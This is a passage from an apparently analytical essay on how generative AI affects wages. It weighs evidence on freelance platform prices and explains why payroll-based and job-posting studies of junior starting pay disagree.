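A neighbourhood's average advertised pay also changes when employers there advertise a different mix of jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that the average AI exposure of advertised jobs fell after ChatGPT's release. Shifts between occupations account for about 90% of the part of that fall that observable job characteristics explain. Exposed jobs usually pay more, so advertising fewer of them lowers average pay. The Revelio estimates largely avoid this problem because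 they follow the same occupation at the same firm.

### Prices for freelance work

When demand drops, pay should fall sooner on freelance platforms than in ordinary employment. Clients and freelancers agree on a new price for each job, so there is no existing salary to protect and clients have little reason to worry about morale. If pay fell on these platforms but not in salaried work, rigid wages would be a likely reason.

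The best-known early study, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, covers the first months after ChatGPT's release. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, freelancers in exposed writing services had 2% fewer jobs a month and 5% lower monthly earnings. Monthly earnings depend on both the number of jobs and the pay for each, so these figures imply that earnings per job fell by about 3%. That fall could reflect smaller jobs instead of lower rates.

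Later research mostly measures the number of jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues that found postings for writing and coding jobs that AI can automate fell by 21% relative to more manual work. Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest falls in short jobs. These results show that clients want less of this work, but not what happened to its price.

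The most recent evidence seems to point to higher prices. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) finds that Upwork postings for projects involving AI have fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than those for other projects in the same category and month. All of the researchers work for OpenAI or Upwork, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates well-paid work.

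A higher budget may reflect a larger project. Chin and colleagues find that AI-related postings ask for slightly more tasks on average and combine them in less common ways. Budgets are also what clients say they will spend, which may differ from what they pay. Most importantly, the 52% compares AI projects with other projects at the same time, so it can't show whether the price of a given piece of work has risen or fallen since 2022.

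A change in the mix of jobs can also raise the average price. Suppose clients post ten articles at $100 each and two campaigns at $1,000 each, an average of $250. If they then write six of the articles with ChatGPT, the average rises to $400, although no job pays more than before. This may have happened, since postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall.

The price per job can also fall while freelancers earn more per hour. A writer who used to spend two hours on a $100 article might now finish it in one hour with AI and charge $80. The price has dropped by 20%, but the hourly rate has risen from $50 to $80. If the writer can't find enough articles to fill the extra time, monthly income may still fall. A study that measured only one of these figures could mislead readers about the other two.

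Freelancers can also move to other work. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and colleagues, which found that freelancers whose work was more exposed to AI began to bid for higher-value contracts, although their specialised experience limited how far they could switch. Their average contract may therefore be worth more even if the price of their old work has fallen. The freelance evidence suggests that demand has fallen, but it doesn't yet settle whether prices fall when they are free to.

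### Why the payroll records look different

The table lists the main differences between the payroll study and the study by Azar and colleagues.

| | Azar and colleagues | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Could it explain the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | Six sectors with a lot of office work | All sectors | Partly |
| Comparison | Same occupation at the same firm or in the same industry | Average pay of everyone in a group | Partly |
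| Source of starting pay | Partly predicted, plus advertisements | Employers' payroll records | The size of the fall, but probably not all of it |
| Beginners | Junior rank, any age | Aged 22 to 25 | Very little |
| Size of firm | Largest falls at large firms | Mostly larger firms | No |
| Exposure score | Eloundou and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues | No |

The studies' results probably differ mostly because they cover different industries. Among six office sectors, Azar and colleagues find the largest falls in information, finance and professional services, and no statistically significant falls in real estate, company management or administrative services. The payroll study's pay figures also include exposed jobs in manufacturing, health care and retail, such as bookkeepers at a factory. If starting pay fell 7.5% in the six office sectors and not at all elsewhere, and those sectors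 employed 40% of young people in exposed jobs, the average fall across all exposed jobs for young people would be only 3%.

A modest shift in hiring from customer service to better-paid occupations raises the payroll study's average wages by about 2%, which could hide much of a 3% fall. Azar and colleagues hold the mix of occupations and firms constant, so their estimates should show a fall that these averages miss. But changes in the mix of ranks could exaggerate the fall in their overall figure, so their separate estimate for juniors is the better one to compare with the payroll records.

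Revelio's predicted salaries could exaggerate the fall, but they can't have created all of it, because advertised pay fell too. OEWS also uses pay reported by employers, but its estimate is too sensitive to weighting to add much evidence about the size of the fall. Advertised pay can also differ from what recruits earn, since an employer could advertise less and still pay the person it hires as much as before. Detecting this would require payroll records.

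The studies disagree about young people, and this can't be because some define beginners by rank and others by age. In the Revelio data, pay fell for juniors aged 22 to 30, and most 22-to-25-year-olds are presumably in junior positions. The different definitions help more to explain the results for older recruits, whose starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed work in the payroll data. Many of them would be joining at higher ranks, where Azar and colleagues find smaller falls or no clear fall.

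Firm size makes the conflict harder to explain. At firms with more than 250 employees, *β* is −0.146, more than twice the −0.066 at firms with fewer than 50. The payroll panel consists mainly of larger firms, so the effect should be easier to detect there.

A fall of about 5% in junior starting pay, limited to office industries, is consistent with both studies. It also roughly fits the Census earnings records, in which young hires' earnings fell 2.7 points more in exposed industries, though that estimate is imprecise. A 10.8% fall in young people's starting pay across all exposed work does not fit the payroll study. It would take up about half the height of that study's chart for new hires, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed it.
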